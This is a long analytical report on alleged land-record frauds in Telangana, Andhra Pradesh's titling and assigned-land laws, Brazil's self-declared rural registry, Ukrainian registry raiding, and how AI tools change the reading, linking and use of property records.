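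In July, BRS general secretary RS Praveen Kumar made a larger claim, that nearly 22,000 transfers had gone through Bhu Bharati without the owners' knowledge or consent, as Telangana Today's *RS Praveen Kumar alleges large-scale irregularities in Bhu Bharati portal* (2026) reports. Andhrajyothy later gave the same number for suspicious transactions found by the Dharani audit. Both figures may come from one list that each side blames on the other's portal. The BRS has demanded that the government publish the inquiry report. Publication would help settle the matter, especially if the report included plot numbers, because owners could then look up their own land and are the people most likely to know whether they sold it.

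### Government land that became saleable

Telangana keeps a list of land that nobody may sell without official clearance. It covers government land, temple land, Wakf land (Islamic endowments) and assigned land, which the state has granted to poor households, usually on condition that they don't sell it. The registration software is supposed to block any deed for a plot on the list, so someone who wants to sell such a plot must get it removed from the list or make it look like a different plot.

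An operator can do the second with sub-numbers. Suppose plot 80 is on the list, and the operator creates a plot 80/7 with a private owner. If the software looks only for an exact match, 80/7 can be sold. The CID suspects something like this happened with Bhoodan land, which landowners donated for the landless from 1951 onwards. Andhrajyothy reports that investigators found new sub-numbers that created private ownership of such land, and that the people involved used court cases and interim orders as cover.

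India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), had already documented this kind of weakness in its *Report No. 3 of 2022* (2024), which covers the year to March 2021. According to The New Indian Express' *Telangana* (2024), the deed registration software, a centralized successor to CARD, accepted parts of a plot for registration even when the whole plot was on the prohibited list. The list had 1.29 million entries in March 2020, but the software had no field for boundaries. In 598 entries, the plot number was zero. Several departments still weren't submitting details of their prohibited land after Dharani's launch.

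These findings are the strongest evidence about government land because the auditors tested the system and let the department reply. The department did not deny the gaps and blamed other departments for not supplying data in the right format. The audit shows that people could have registered prohibited land, but it does not measure how much they registered. It also mostly covers the period before Dharani. CAG sent the report to the state government in August 2022, but the assembly received it only in February 2024, after the change of government.

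The figures for missing land are much less reliable. A mid-2025 Deccan Chronicle article reported that about 12,000 temples had owned 84,195 acres, and that nearly 25,000 of those acres were untraceable after the records update. That would leave about 59,000 acres, but the article says only 49,000 remained when officials uploaded the data to Dharani. Either the loss was about 35,000 acres or one of the other figures is wrong.

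The newspaper reports that Wakf land fell from around 74,000 acres to 45,564, and that 28,436 acres are believed to have become private. The last figure is the difference between the other two, so it is only as precise as the rounded 74,000. The article attributes its figures generally to revenue department data and cites no audit of the Wakf totals.

The article's largest claim, about assigned land, is also its weakest. It says that all 2.27 million acres of it reportedly vanished from the updated records, and that private land grew by 2.5 million acres between 2014 and 2020. The similar sizes suggest that officials may have reclassified assigned land as private. The families who had received the land gained a more valuable right if officials put it in their names, but lost their claim to get it back if officials put it in the names of people who had bought it illegally. The acreage totals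 don't show which happened. Some of the growth in private land may also be fictitious, since the land recorded under invented sub-numbers in certain districts came to nearly 600,000 acres.

An official check on assigned land produced a far lower number, though it covered only part of the state. According to The Hindu, CAG found third parties illegally occupying 12,666 acres in 24 mandals, or subdistricts, with a market value of Rs 11 billion. If the same average held across Telangana's roughly 600 mandals, the total would be about 320,000 acres, a seventh of what supposedly vanished. That would still be a lot of land taken from poor households or the state. But illegal occupation is a different problem from a missing entry, because someone can take over a field while its entry in the database stays intact.

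The headline figure of 22 lakh (2.2 million) acres is for forest land. The forest department was supposed to have 6.67 million acres, but a survey found 4.39 million. Dharani can't have caused the discrepancy, because the survey ended in January 2018, almost three years before the portal opened. The discrepancy may be old, but the records update that began in 2017 may have made it permanent by giving private holders passbooks for disputed forest.

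The list can also harm owners. Telangana Today reports complaints that officials deliberately put genuine private land on it, which stops the owner from selling. Srinivas Reddy replies that his government has not added any land and is correcting a list it inherited, according to Deccan Chronicle. An official who can add or remove plots could take money for doing either, much as the village accountant could when he controlled copies.

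### Registration fees that never arrived

The best-documented fraud took money from the state but did not change who owned the land. Farmers who could not use the portal went to private online service centres, whose operators booked their slots and paid the stamp duty and registration fee for them. In January 2026, police in Jangaon arrested 15 people accused of keeping these payments, and nine others were still missing, according to Telangana Today's *Jangaon police nab 15 in Dharani and Bhu Bharathi registration scam* (2026). The state lost Rs 39 million.

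The South First counts 1,080 registration documents in two districts and says the operators took the full fee in cash and used hacking tools such as Burp Suite, which security testers use to intercept and alter messages between a web browser and a website. If the portal relied on the browser's message for the amount paid, an operator could take Rs 36,000 from a farmer, pay a token amount, change the message and print a receipt for the full amount. NewsMeter's *Warangal* (2026) says the gang manipulated fee receipts, which fits this explanation. Checking directly with the bank that the money had arrived would have caught this.

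The minister's list from the same month has 1,109 documents and a loss of nearly Rs 40 million. The average loss per document is about Rs 36,000 in both cases, so most of the documents are almost certainly the same, and adding the two totals would count the fraud twice.

The Siasat Daily's *Forensic audit of Dharani to be held in all Telangana districts* reports that opposition politicians claimed far larger sums, from Rs 10 billion to Rs 150 billion, and that Srinivas Reddy dismissed these claims as false. The known figures support him, since even if all 4,848 transactions with discrepancies had lost Rs 36,000 each, the total would be about Rs 175 million. A later audit could find more, but the total would have to be at least 57 times as large to reach the opposition's lowest figure.

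The farmers paid in full and have registered deeds, but the state never received the money and could try to collect it from them. Farmers who needed an operator's help are the most exposed, and a survey question about whether they had paid a bribe would have missed them.

### Accusations from both parties

In September 2026 the chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, told the state assembly that Dharani had enabled a land scam worth Rs 1 trillion, according to Andhrajyothy. If the scam consisted of the 22,000 suspicious transactions, they would have to average about Rs 45 million each. Some plots near Hyderabad are worth far more than that, but the list also includes missing fees and village farmland, so its average is unlikely to be close to that figure.

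Eight days later the government appointed a separate panel for 16 cases. Deccan Chronicle's *4-Member Panel To Probe Land Irregularities Linked To KCR* (2026) reports that the cases include properties linked to Chandrashekar Rao (KCR). On 5 December, Srinivas Reddy said that the Dharani inquiry would expose the role of powerful people from that time, Andhrajyothy reports. Police have mostly named or arrested operators, middlemen and local officials. That may be because investigators start with lower-level suspects, because the evidence that would implicate senior figures is gone, or because senior figures were not involved.

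Dileep (2026), in *Telangana adds another Special Enquiry Team to probe Dharani and Bhu Bharathi*, points out that the Congress government has opened investigations into nearly every major programme of its predecessor, with few results. The piece appeared in Telangana Today, so it is not neutral either. But the observation is correct for Dharani. The government ordered its first audit two years ago and still has no finding against a senior politician. The BRS alleges, without offering data, that officials reject 98 percent of applications under Bhu Bharati and approve only those of influential people.

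The table compares the largest claims with what auditors and police have reported. No court is reported to have ruled on any of them.

| | Largest claim | Reported by auditors or police |
|---|---|---|
| Altered ownership entries | Rs 1 trillion of land, including government land | About 22,000 suspicious transactions of all kinds; one transfer worth about Rs 900 million under investigation |
| Government land made saleable | 2.27 million acres of assigned land gone from the records | Software that accepted parts of prohibited plots; 12,666 acres of assigned land illegally occupied in 24 mandals |
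| Diverted fees | Rs 10 billion to Rs 150 billion | About Rs 39 million; 15 arrests |

The claims exceed the findings most for fees, where missing payments are easy to count. For land, investigators still have to decide which of several conflicting records was right before anyone altered it, and the true figure could be many times what they have established so far.

The government's main remedy is to identify plots more accurately. By August 2026 it had resurveyed 276 villages, and it plans to give every plot a unique number called Bhudhar, modelled on Aadhaar. A new survey should expose recorded acres that don't exist, and a fixed number would make it harder to hide a prohibited plot behind a new sub-number. Neither would stop somebody with a working login from changing the owner's name. An automatic message to the listed owner before any change takes effect might prevent this if the register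 has the right phone number, which it often lacked in 2018. Tenants would not get the message because their names are no longer in the record.

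## Land claimed through registers in Andhra Pradesh, Brazil and Ukraine

Most of the frauds alleged in Telangana required a login, or a friend who had one. But people can also gain or lose land through a register's ordinary rules, or because a government changes those rules.

Bangalore's developers read land registers to look for owners in trouble, but people can also write false claims into a register, creating records that banks, buyers and officials may then rely on. Brazil let almost anyone write entries, and raiders in Ukraine wrote them using the powers of notaries and registrars. A government can also redefine entries, as Andhra Pradesh did. This leaves the names in the database alone but changes what a listed owner may do with the land, or whether a court may still overrule the entry.

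### Andhra Pradesh's attempt to make entries final

Title in India is only presumptive, so an owner who finds the wrong name in the record can still win in court. *The Andhra Pradesh Land Titling Act, 2022*, enacted in October 2023, was meant to change this. A title registration officer would draft a new record from existing papers, publish it and invite claims. The officer would enter undisputed plots and send disputes to an appellate officer, a serving or retired senior official. Two years after the state announced that the record was complete, every entry not under dispute would become conclusive evidence of ownership.

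A final record could help small owners, who are least able to pay for a lawyer when a rival produces an old deed. The India Forum's *The New Land Reform of Andhra Pradesh* (2024) cites a 2006 committee that found 60 to 70 percent of petitions to district collectors were about land disputes. The act also let people register leases, customary rights, sale agreements and the interests of occupants, including the kinds of claim that, according to Raman, Bhoomi had left out.

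But they had to file in time. A published notice counted as notice to everyone with an interest in the land, whether or not they saw it. A family might leave to work on building sites in another state, and a neighbour might get himself listed as the owner of their field. If the family came home after 26 months, the entry would already be final. Goutham Venki's lawsuit in Karnataka succeeded because the court was willing to question whether the record was correct, which a conclusive record is meant to prevent.

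The act also put deadlines on lawsuits. Anyone with a pending case had six months to record it with the officer, or nine with permission and a fine, and otherwise the case lapsed. The winner then had 15 days to record the judgment, or 22 with permission and a fine, before it became unenforceable. A farmer could win after ten years in court and lose the benefit by missing this second deadline, which a company with a legal department would be much less likely to miss.

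Critics also objected that the act let the state's land authority appoint "any person" as an officer. The News Minute's *Andhra Pradesh* reports a minister's claim that the national model for the law had required a government official. *Andhra Pradesh's land reforms* (Brahmaji, 2026) describes another complaint, that the state had left out the model's independent dispute officer and tribunal.

The party behind the act, the YSR Congress Party (YSRCP), lost power in 2024, and the new government repealed the act that July. *The Andhra Pradesh Land Titling Repeal Act, 2024* gives reasons including the risk that local politicians would influence the officers and the cost to small farmers of going to the High Court. According to South First's *Andhra Pradesh Cabinet explores ways to help tenant farmers get crop loans*, small owners also feared that the state would keep their original deeds and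 give them copies.

The government's central objection was sound, because the act barred civil courts from deciding anything that its officers had the power to decide. However, the government overstated other parts of its case. It said that officers rather than civil courts would decide inheritances, but the act sent serious inheritance disputes to the civil courts. It also said that people would have to go to the High Court instead of lower courts, although they could first object to the appellate officer.

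The act was repealed in less than ten months, so no entry could have become conclusive. Both sides' predictions about who would gain remain untested.

### Permission to sell assigned land

Another change by the same YSRCP government, concerning assigned land, did take effect. Assigned land in Andhra Pradesh meant plots of up to five acres, held mainly by Dalit families. A 1977 law had banned sales of these plots and cancelled earlier sales. Enforcement was weak, and The India Forum says larger farmers sometimes took over the plots.

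*The Andhra Pradesh Assigned Lands (Prohibition Of Transfers) (Amendment) Act, 2023* let families sell farmland 20 years after they received it, "without further reference to the government". It also entitled them to market-value compensation if the state took the land back for a public purpose. During the first 20 years they still could not sell it, and they could lease it only to the state's green energy corporation, which could use it as it saw fit.

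Supporters said full ownership would give poor farmers dignity, access to loans and a better bargaining position with the large farmers who were already using their land. Opponents feared families would sell and become landless labourers. Both could happen. If a large farmer bought a plot informally in 2005 and has farmed it ever since, the law now lets him get a proper deed. But he already has the land, so the family that sold it can't ask for much in return.

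In November 2023, the chief minister, Jagan Mohan Reddy, handed out titles to 1.5 million farmers for 2.7 million acres of assigned land, about 1.8 acres each. According to South First's *Andhra Pradesh promises October fix for 13.6 lakh acres* (2025), officials freed 1.36 million acres for sale by removing them from the state's prohibited list, about half the area covered by the titles. The next government concluded that officials had freed 570,000 of those acres against the rules, and it stopped all registrations in August 2024. Complaints described ineligible beneficiaries and communal land registered as private property. If the complaints are accurate, some officials used the new rule to write false entries, treating land as old assigned land when it was not.

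Only about 25,000 acres had been registered at the deed offices by then, less than 2 percent of the land freed, and about a third of those acres had been taken off the prohibited list illegally. An MP told India's Parliament that almost 40,000 acres of assigned land had been sold at nominal prices to proxies of YSRCP leaders, and that owners who refused to sell had their land put on the prohibited list. That is more than the total area registered, so the claim can be true only if many of the deals were informal. Construction World's *Andhra Pradesh Launches Probe into Biggest-Ever Land Scams in India* quotes the state's top revenue official as saying there could be agreements and powers of attorney outside the registration system.

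In September 2026 the government sorted most of the land into groups. The acreages come from Andhrajyothy.

| Land | Acres | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Holders have valid freehold rights | 785,500 | Owners may register sales |
| Eligible, but officials never completed the paperwork | 64,143 | Owners may register sales |
| Not water bodies | 24,261 | Owners may register sales |
| "Dotted" land, where old registers have dots instead of an owner's name | 17,897 | Owners may register sales |
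| Private land wrongly listed as assigned | 5,422 | Owners may register sales |
| Assigned less than 20 years ago | 28,292 | Owners must wait |
| Freed against the rules | 38,733 | Blocked, inquiry ordered |
| Not in the beneficiaries' possession | 25,486 | Blocked, inquiry ordered |

The first five rows total about 897,000 acres, which matches the 900,000 that the revenue minister announced, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Govt Clears Registration of 9 Lakh Acres of Freehold Lands*. He said another 400,000 acres faced an inquiry. The order blocks fewer than 65,000 acres outright, in two groups, and also holds back land that the database lists as assigned with no further evidence. So the earlier figure of 570,000 acres is a poor estimate of the amount of land stolen. The 25,486 acres that beneficiaries no longer held are a better sign of loss, although some families may have lost their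 plots long before 2023.

The share of doubtful land also varied by place. Andhrajyothy's *Land* (2026) reports that in Chittoor district the government cleared 53,917 acres and kept 105,409 on hold.

In July 2024 a fire at the sub-collector's office in Madanapalle destroyed 2,440 files, possibly including some of the evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Tirupati* reports that investigators suspected somebody wanted to erase evidence of fraudulent land deals, especially registrations of freehold land. According to The Hans India's *Preliminary probe suggests deliberate arson to erase evidence*, the office's security cameras had not worked for 11 days. A database may show that an official took a plot off the list, but investigators may still need the paper file to learn whether a poor family received it 20 years earlier.

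The inquiry also hurt families who had followed the rules. For 25 months, they could not register sales of land they were legally entitled to sell. Andhrajyothy reported that the state set deadlines in November 2026 for officials to decide on freehold applications.

### Boundaries that claimants draw themselves in Brazil

Brazil's Rural Environmental Registry (CAR, from its Portuguese initials) maps rural properties so that the authorities can check whether landholders keep part of their land under native vegetation, as the 2012 Forest Code requires. It is not supposed to establish ownership. Claimants draw the boundaries themselves. Insper's *How does the Rural Environmental Registry (CAR) work in Brazil* explains that the system does not automatically compare these boundaries with the records of the land agency, the tax service or the land registry offices.

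People use CAR to grab public land, as the Climate Policy Initiative (2022) points out, although by law an entry does not count towards recognition of ownership or possession. Suppose a man clears 300 hectares of public forest for pasture and draws a boundary around it in CAR. He now has an official registration number and a map to show to someone who wants to buy his claim. If a future government offers titles to people already occupying public land, the entry will also make his occupation look older and more orderly than it was.

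Using the register to protect forests made false entries more valuable, because each bank or trader that asks for a CAR number gives land grabbers another reason to get one. *Land use transformations and tenure conflicts in the Cerrado-Caatinga frontier* (Espindola et al., 2026) reports that public banks now require compliance with CAR before they lend to farmers. Furumo, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe CAR as an important support for the Amazon Soy Moratorium, an agreement by traders not to buy soy from newly cleared land, but also as a tool that people increasingly use to bolster illegal claims.

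A false boundary can also hide illegal clearing. In the Amazon forest, landholders generally have to keep 80 percent of their property forested. A rancher who has cleared all of his 100 hectares can draw a boundary that takes in 400 hectares of neighbouring public forest. On the map, he has 500 hectares and has cleared only 20 percent. Britaldo Soares Filho, who coordinated a large study of CAR at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG), describes how false declarations are used both to conceal clearing and to take land in Amazonas Atual's *Amazônia possui maior área com registros falsos e grilagem de terra* (2024).

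In 2022, private entries in Brazil's register overlapped 422,000 square kilometres of public land, an area about the size of California, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Imóveis privados ocupam 422 mil km2 de terras públicas* (2022). The authorities had validated 0.49 percent of registered properties.

Pará Terra Boa's *Pará é o estado com mais registros de CAR sobrepostos* (2025) gives the UFMG team's later counts for the Amazon. The team found 206,495 entries on undesignated public land, 13,433 in conservation areas and 2,360 on Indigenous land. About 93 percent of these overlaps were therefore on undesignated land, which the state owns but has not yet set aside for any purpose, and where a claimant had the best chance of eventually getting a title. The entries on Indigenous land could still cover a large area, because the count treats a sliver along a border the same as a claim to thousands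 of hectares.

Some entries overlap because people draw boundaries badly, or because families were living in a forest before the state turned it into a reserve, so Pará Terra Boa goes too far in calling the overlapping entries in two states fraudulent. The counts measure how much land has conflicting claims, not how many claimants lied. The public version of the national map generally leaves out claimants' names, so it is hard to tell a few large land grabbers from many small ones.

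Officials have been slow to check entries. According to Instituto Socioambiental's *The Brazilian Supreme Court (STF) demands swift analysis of the CAR*, they had analysed only 10 percent almost 14 years after the law passed. Folha's 2022 article said that 23.8 percent had gone through "some type" of analysis, so the two sources must define analysis differently. Between 2024 and 2025, entries overlapping conservation areas grew by 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for all entries.

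The government has known about the problem for years. In 2023 ENCCLA, Brazil's national strategy against corruption and money laundering, examined how gaps in the rules for CAR and two land agency databases helped people grab public land in the Amazon. The Supreme Court has ordered faster checks, and states can cancel entries on Indigenous land, but cancelling an entry does not remove the cattle on the land or the person who put them there.

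Deciding what the public land is for may help more, because a private claim is much less likely to become a title once the land is a reserve or an Indigenous territory. Repórter Brasil's *Área igual a de 3 países vira terra de ninguém* (2025) puts undesignated public forest in the Amazon at 56.5 million hectares. In a speech at the end of her term as environment minister, Silva said that the government had sent 12.4 million hectares of federal land to the body that decides on its use. Even if all of that were Amazon forest, it would be less than a quarter of the undesignated area.

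### Registry raiding in Ukraine

In Brazil a false entry has no legal force, so the claimant has to persuade people to treat it as if it did, whereas Ukrainian raiders could get a false entry that took legal effect immediately.

From January 2016, Ukraine gave notaries, local councils and accredited public enterprises broad powers to register property and companies. The government wanted to shorten queues and reduce bribes by letting people choose their registrar, but this also let fraudsters choose the least honest or least careful one.

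A raider could steal a company by giving a registrar forged minutes of a shareholders' meeting that appointed a new director. Once the registrar entered the name, the new director could legally sign for the company. He could sell its warehouse to a second firm, which could resell it to a third before the owners noticed. The last buyer would then claim to have relied on the official register in good faith.

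Raiders targeted farms through their leases. Ukraine banned most farmland sales until July 2021, so large farms rented their fields from hundreds or thousands of small owners. Raiders obtained or forged a new lease for a plot that was already rented out, had it registered, and sent men and combine harvesters when the crop was ripe. Officials had not fully transferred the records of leases from before 2013 to the electronic register, so even an honest registrar could look up a plot and find no tenant. A court might restore the original lease a year later, after someone else had sold the wheat.

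Some raids did not need a dishonest registrar. Notaries sign entries with a digital key, and thieves copied keys from infected computers or got them from office staff. The log then showed the change under the name of a notary who knew nothing about it, much as with the borrowed logins in Telangana.

Raiders and the officials they paid clearly gained. The direct losers were often businesses, including big ones, rather than poor households. The new company might even offer a higher rent to a villager who had rented out her plot, but she could also end up with two companies claiming her field and neither paying her.

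The scale of raiding is hard to establish. Police may record a raid as the seizure of a company, as forgery or as fraud. Complaints to the justice ministry include disputes between business partners who both have some claim. Neither count measures how much property the owners got back.

Parliament tightened the rules several times. A law in late 2016 required notarized signatures on important company documents and extended criminal liability to registrars. From 2019, registrars had to check for older farm leases. Another law that year removed the accredited enterprises from the system and required the notary who certified a property sale to register it too. The justice ministry can also cancel a registration and suspend a registrar's access without waiting for a court. This is much faster for victims, but ministry officials could abuse this power over property themselves.

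These measures closed some routes completely, because raiders could no longer use accredited enterprises that had lost access to the registers. They did less to stop corrupt notaries or people using notaries' stolen keys. Their effect after February 2022 is hard to judge because the government shut the registers when Russia invaded, then reopened them only to approved notaries. Any fall in raiding after that could be due to the war, the restrictions or the earlier laws.

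### Finding false claims with open data

Gurstein's criticism of open land records was mainly about people reading the records, rather than changing them. Charging heavy users more or hiding owners' names might address that criticism, but would do little to stop a raider who uses a notary's key to change the register, and could make him harder to catch.

Brazil is the clearest case of published records exposing abuse. The UFMG researchers could lay millions of declared boundaries over maps of public forest because the state published both. Nobody could have counted the overlaps from forged paper deeds in hundreds of local registry offices. Journalists reported the results state by state, and anyone negotiating to buy a ranch could check whether it lay inside a reserve. But the overlaps kept growing after newspapers reported them, because officials still had to check the entries and cancel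 the false ones.

In Ukraine, public access to the property and company registers helped journalists find assets that officials had not declared, and private services began alerting firms to changes in their records. These alerts are most useful against raids, because an owner who learns of a change within hours may be able to stop the next sale. Wartime restrictions on access removed some of this protection, but the state had good reason to worry about what Russia could learn from the registers. In December 2024, a cyberattack that Ukraine blamed on Russia shut down the registers for weeks.

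Redefinition is harder to detect in the data. If Andhra Pradesh had kept its titling act, an entry could have become final without any visible change to the record. Sales of assigned land do leave some trace, because about 25,000 acres reached the deed offices. The state could publish how many buyers registered that land and how their prices compared with those for neighbouring plots. If a few buyers acquired most of it at low prices, the critics were right about who would gain. If families sold to many buyers at ordinary prices, the permission to sell was probably worth something to those families.

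## What AI changes when it can read and act on property records

Anyone who wants to use a land record has to get it, understand it, connect it with other information and pick a plot. Then they have to act, perhaps by making an offer, filing a claim, sending a payment or entering a false name. Computerization mainly made it easier to get the record. A developer outside Bangalore could print the RTC for any plot, but he still needed people to read the deeds, look up the lawsuits and find out which brother had hospital bills. AI now does much of the reading and connecting, and companies sell tools that help pick the plot, but so far AI has changed the final step of acting least.

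| Step | What digitization made cheap | What AI makes cheap | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the record | A copy for one plot | Working through many portals in turn | Title-check companies, researchers |
| Read it | Finding a name or plot number | Interpreting old deeds and legal wording | Banks, developers, a US county |
| Link it | Joining databases that share a number | Matching records with no number in common | Researchers, title-check companies |
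| Choose a target | Sorting by one column, such as loans | Ranking owners by many signs at once | US property investors, city tax offices |
| Act | Registering a sale and updating the record | Drafting deeds, letters and complaints | Buyers, owners, governments |

### Getting and reading five million pages

The best measurements of the first two steps come from a project in Santa Clara County, California, in which nobody lost land. Many old American deeds contain racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. The US Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948, but they stayed in the records. In 2021 California told its counties to find them and strike them out. Santa Clara County has 84 million pages of property records. Two employees who tried reading them by hand got through 89,000 pages.

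*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from Stanford and Princeton did the search with a language model. Software first turned the scanned pages into text. The team then trained a small open model on about 3,000 pages that people had labelled. On 739 other pages, the model found 99.4 percent of those with a covenant and flagged none of the pages without one. A keyword search of the same pages wrongly flagged 28.9 percent of those without a covenant.

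Running the model on 5.2 million pages cost $258, or about a dollar for every 20,000 pages. The team estimated that doing the work by hand would have taken almost ten years and cost $1.4 million. The $258 doesn't include labelling, the researchers' time or converting the scans to text, which took 215 hours on four powerful processors. But even if all that cost a hundred times as much as running the model, the total would be about $26,000.

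In the full collection, the model also wrongly flagged clauses from the 1970s that banned racial discrimination, because its training data contained none. This mistake had not appeared in the test. The team discarded the model's low-confidence flags, then checked 200 of the rest and found two errors.

Small error rates matter a lot when people are searching for something rare. The search turned up about 7,500 deeds with covenants. A model that wrongly flagged one page in 1,000 would have added some 5,200 false alarms. Santa Clara can tolerate false alarms because its lawyers check every clause before anyone redacts it. A land buyer looking for weak titles can tolerate them too, since each one only wastes a visit. False alarms do much more harm to an owner if a government office treats a flag as proof.

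California law requires counties to charge for copies of property records, and Surani and colleagues calculate that buying the copies they used would have cost over $13 million, about 50,000 times what it cost to run the model on them. They avoided the charge by signing a data-sharing agreement with the county. A village accountant's monopoly was valuable because each farmer needed one copy, but as reading gets cheaper, the value shifts to controlling access to all the copies at once.

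### Title checks in India

In India, the private company Landeed says it has already assembled such a collection. Realtynmore's *Landeed Launches ‘Terra’ to Transform Fragmented Indian Property Records* (2026) reports that the company launched its AI title-check service in June with 773 million documents from 26 states and four union territories. A customer enters an address, a survey number or a plain-language question and gets the property's ownership, loans, lawsuits and past sales within seconds. The launch announcement gives no error rate.

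Landeed lists property owners among its intended users, along with banks, developers, brokers and investors. Its website quotes larger customers. A bank says its checks now take under three minutes instead of days, and a land-acquisition executive says their firm checks hundreds of parcels before every purchase. Landeed chose these quotations, so they don't show who most of its customers are. But the executive's firm is the kind of large firm Slee expected to gain most. The bank's faster checks may also help small borrowers.

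Owners can also ask an ordinary chatbot. Landeed asked about a flat in Hyderabad for its comparison *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Terra*. ChatGPT took six minutes and found a current High Court case over part of the same survey number, which is a useful warning for a buyer about to pay a deposit. However, it couldn't confirm who owned the flat or whether it was mortgaged. A company testing its own product on one property proves little, but the result makes sense, because a general chatbot can explain a record as well as a specialist service might and still may not be able to get it.

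State governments are adopting AI too, though most of their projects are recent or still planned. Maharashtra is scanning and indexing registration records from 1865 to 2001 and will let the public search them online, according to the Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra launches ambitious drive to digitise land records dating back to 1865*. ThePrint's *Bihar first state to bring AI committee to land dept* reports that Bihar's land department formed a committee to study how AI could help with records and the state's land survey. Raj's *Bihar Government to Set Up AI Cells in Every District* (2026) reports that the state was also encouraging officials to use tools such as ChatGPT.

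AI can't fix an incorrect record by reading it better. Singh (2026), in *The missing grammar of land governance*, points out that a plot's map, deed, court order and actual occupant often disagree, and warns that careless digitization "merely gives inherited errors new authority". AI could help by listing these contradictions. But if it produces one confident answer from conflicting sources, it hides the contradictions that a court would want to know about.

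### Connecting one record with another

Databases are easy to join when they share a number, such as a survey number or an Aadhaar number. Old deeds in Santa Clara had no parcel number or modern address, and everyone involved at first expected locating the properties to take a huge amount of manual work. But many deeds cited a subdivision map by name, book and page. A language model extracted those details, and software matched them with the county surveyor's list of maps. This located 79 percent of the properties with covenants to within a few blocks.

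By mapping the deeds, Surani and colleagues found that ten developers were behind roughly a third of the covenants. Linking records exposed powerful people here, much as it did when researchers laid Brazil's declared property boundaries over maps of public forest. *AI for scaling legal reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, estimates that one in three of the county's properties had a covenant in 1950, revised from one in four in the draft.

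Indian governments are linking more of the records themselves. In September 2026, the Hindi news site Jagran described a plan to connect maps, registrations and court cases, so that a search for a plot would also show its loans and disputes. According to Outlook Money's *How the new property registration reforms could transform the real estate sector*, Karnataka's planned platform would combine Bhoomi with the databases for deeds, surveys, villages and towns. That could close the gap at the edge of towns, where the same plot can now appear in two systems. It would also let anybody allowed to search the platform find a plot's weaknesses in one place.

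Land records can be linked to other systems without being opened to everyone. IANS's *Govt explores integrating land records with Unified Lending Interface* (2026) describes a proposal to connect them to a national system for loan applications. A lender would see a farmer's data with her consent. A farmer who needs money for seed can't easily refuse, but there would be no reason to give the data to a stranger looking for indebted owners. The restriction would achieve little if the same loans remained visible on a public page.

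Tax offices can use linked data against owners who pay too little. *Algorithms of Accountability* (2025), from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, reports that AI tools in city administration had identified more than Rs 230 million in unassessed property tax. It doesn't include how much the cities later collected or whether the owners were rich.

Karnataka's revenue minister, Krishna Byre Gowda, complained that some people had built 5,000 square feet and were paying tax on 500, and said that finding them didn't take very complex technology, according to Deccan Herald's *Move over touts, AI to help citizens draft property documents in Karnataka*. If so, officials' ignorance wasn't the main reason the tax went unpaid. Punjab in Pakistan had a database of landowners for years and still collected little farm tax from the larger ones. AI makes it easier to list people who owe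 money and harder for officials to claim they didn't know, but someone still has to bill people with political connections.

### Picking the owner to approach

American property investors already buy software that helps them choose which properties to pursue. Some are wholesalers, who sign a contract to buy a house cheaply and then sell the contract to another buyer at a profit. PropStream, a property data company, advertises an AI "Foreclosure Factor" that helps wholesalers find homeowners at risk of foreclosure and sign contracts with them first. A rival, DealMachine (2026), announced in July that investors could search its data in ordinary language and feed the results into their other software.

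The harm wholesalers can do is clearer than AI's part in it. *A Quick Sale, But at What Price?*, an article from AARP, the American organization for older people, describes wholesalers who comb public records for foreclosures, divorces and recent deaths. A Nebraska regulator told AARP that sellers lose an average of $50,000 to more than $100,000 in equity. That average presumably covers the bad deals regulators hear about, since sellers who were happy with the price have no reason to complain. The article doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't show whether the new tools have increased the number of victims.

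PropStream's tool and the Stanford model both look for things people defined beforehand, but agents can also search for patterns nobody has described to them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its AI model had found an unusual enzyme system in DNA data with only high-level direction from scientists. The researchers had about 950 agents work on a massive database, according to Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026).

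A similar instruction for land might be to find plots with inconsistent papers. Agents could look for owners who have died, gaps in a chain of deeds, or sub-plots whose combined area exceeds that of the original plot. Both auditors and land thieves could use the resulting list. The DNA search took 21 hours. If all 950 agents worked for that whole time, and each title check took the six minutes that ChatGPT needed in Hyderabad, they could check about 200,000 plots.

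The DNA search is also a reason for caution about such lists. Anthropic doesn't yet know what the enzyme system does, and an agent that found an odd land record might similarly not be able to tell whether it was a fraud, a typing error or a family arrangement. There is also some doubt about how independently the agents worked. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that a scientist who did doctoral research in Copenhagen called the discovery essentially the same finding as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, a broker who can recognize a weak land title might still get much better results than a stranger with the same agents.

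### From a target to an action

Wholesalers were already sending flyers and making robocalls in bulk, so AI probably helps them more with choosing whom to contact than with making the offer. It may change legal paperwork more. Deccan Herald reports that Karnataka is introducing an AI tool that lets people draft their own agreements and deeds without a middleman. The tool could save money for the many people who register deeds through an agent, if they are paying for the drafting, but it won't remove any part of the fee that the agent passes on to a clerk.

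Karnataka counts more than 3.5 million changes of ownership in its records between April 2024 and February 2026 as automatic, according to The Realty Today's *Karnataka automates 98% of khata transfers*. In the workflow that the 2025 draft study describes, however, a revenue inspector still approved each change. This is ordinary software rather than AI, but if the state drops the inspector's approval, it will remove both the opportunity to demand a bribe for it and the chance to notice a suspicious deed at that stage.

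The checks at registration would then matter more. A 2025 Karnataka government bill provides for electronic checks against the original property records and lets the state require documents such as a land sketch or a title deed. PropNewsTime's *Karnataka to launch AI-driven Kaveri 3.0 and GIS land stack* (2026) reports that the state also plans to use AI in the next version of its registration system.

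AI could soon influence payments as well. In August 2026, Karnataka launched a crop survey that combines AI with satellite images and drones, as Deccan Chronicle's *Karnataka Launches AI-Powered Digital Crop Survey Initiative* (2026) reports. If the survey's results replace officials' entries, false entries for insurance claims become harder to sell. But if the software mistakes a farmer's groundnuts for weeds, the farmer would need someone with the authority to overrule it.

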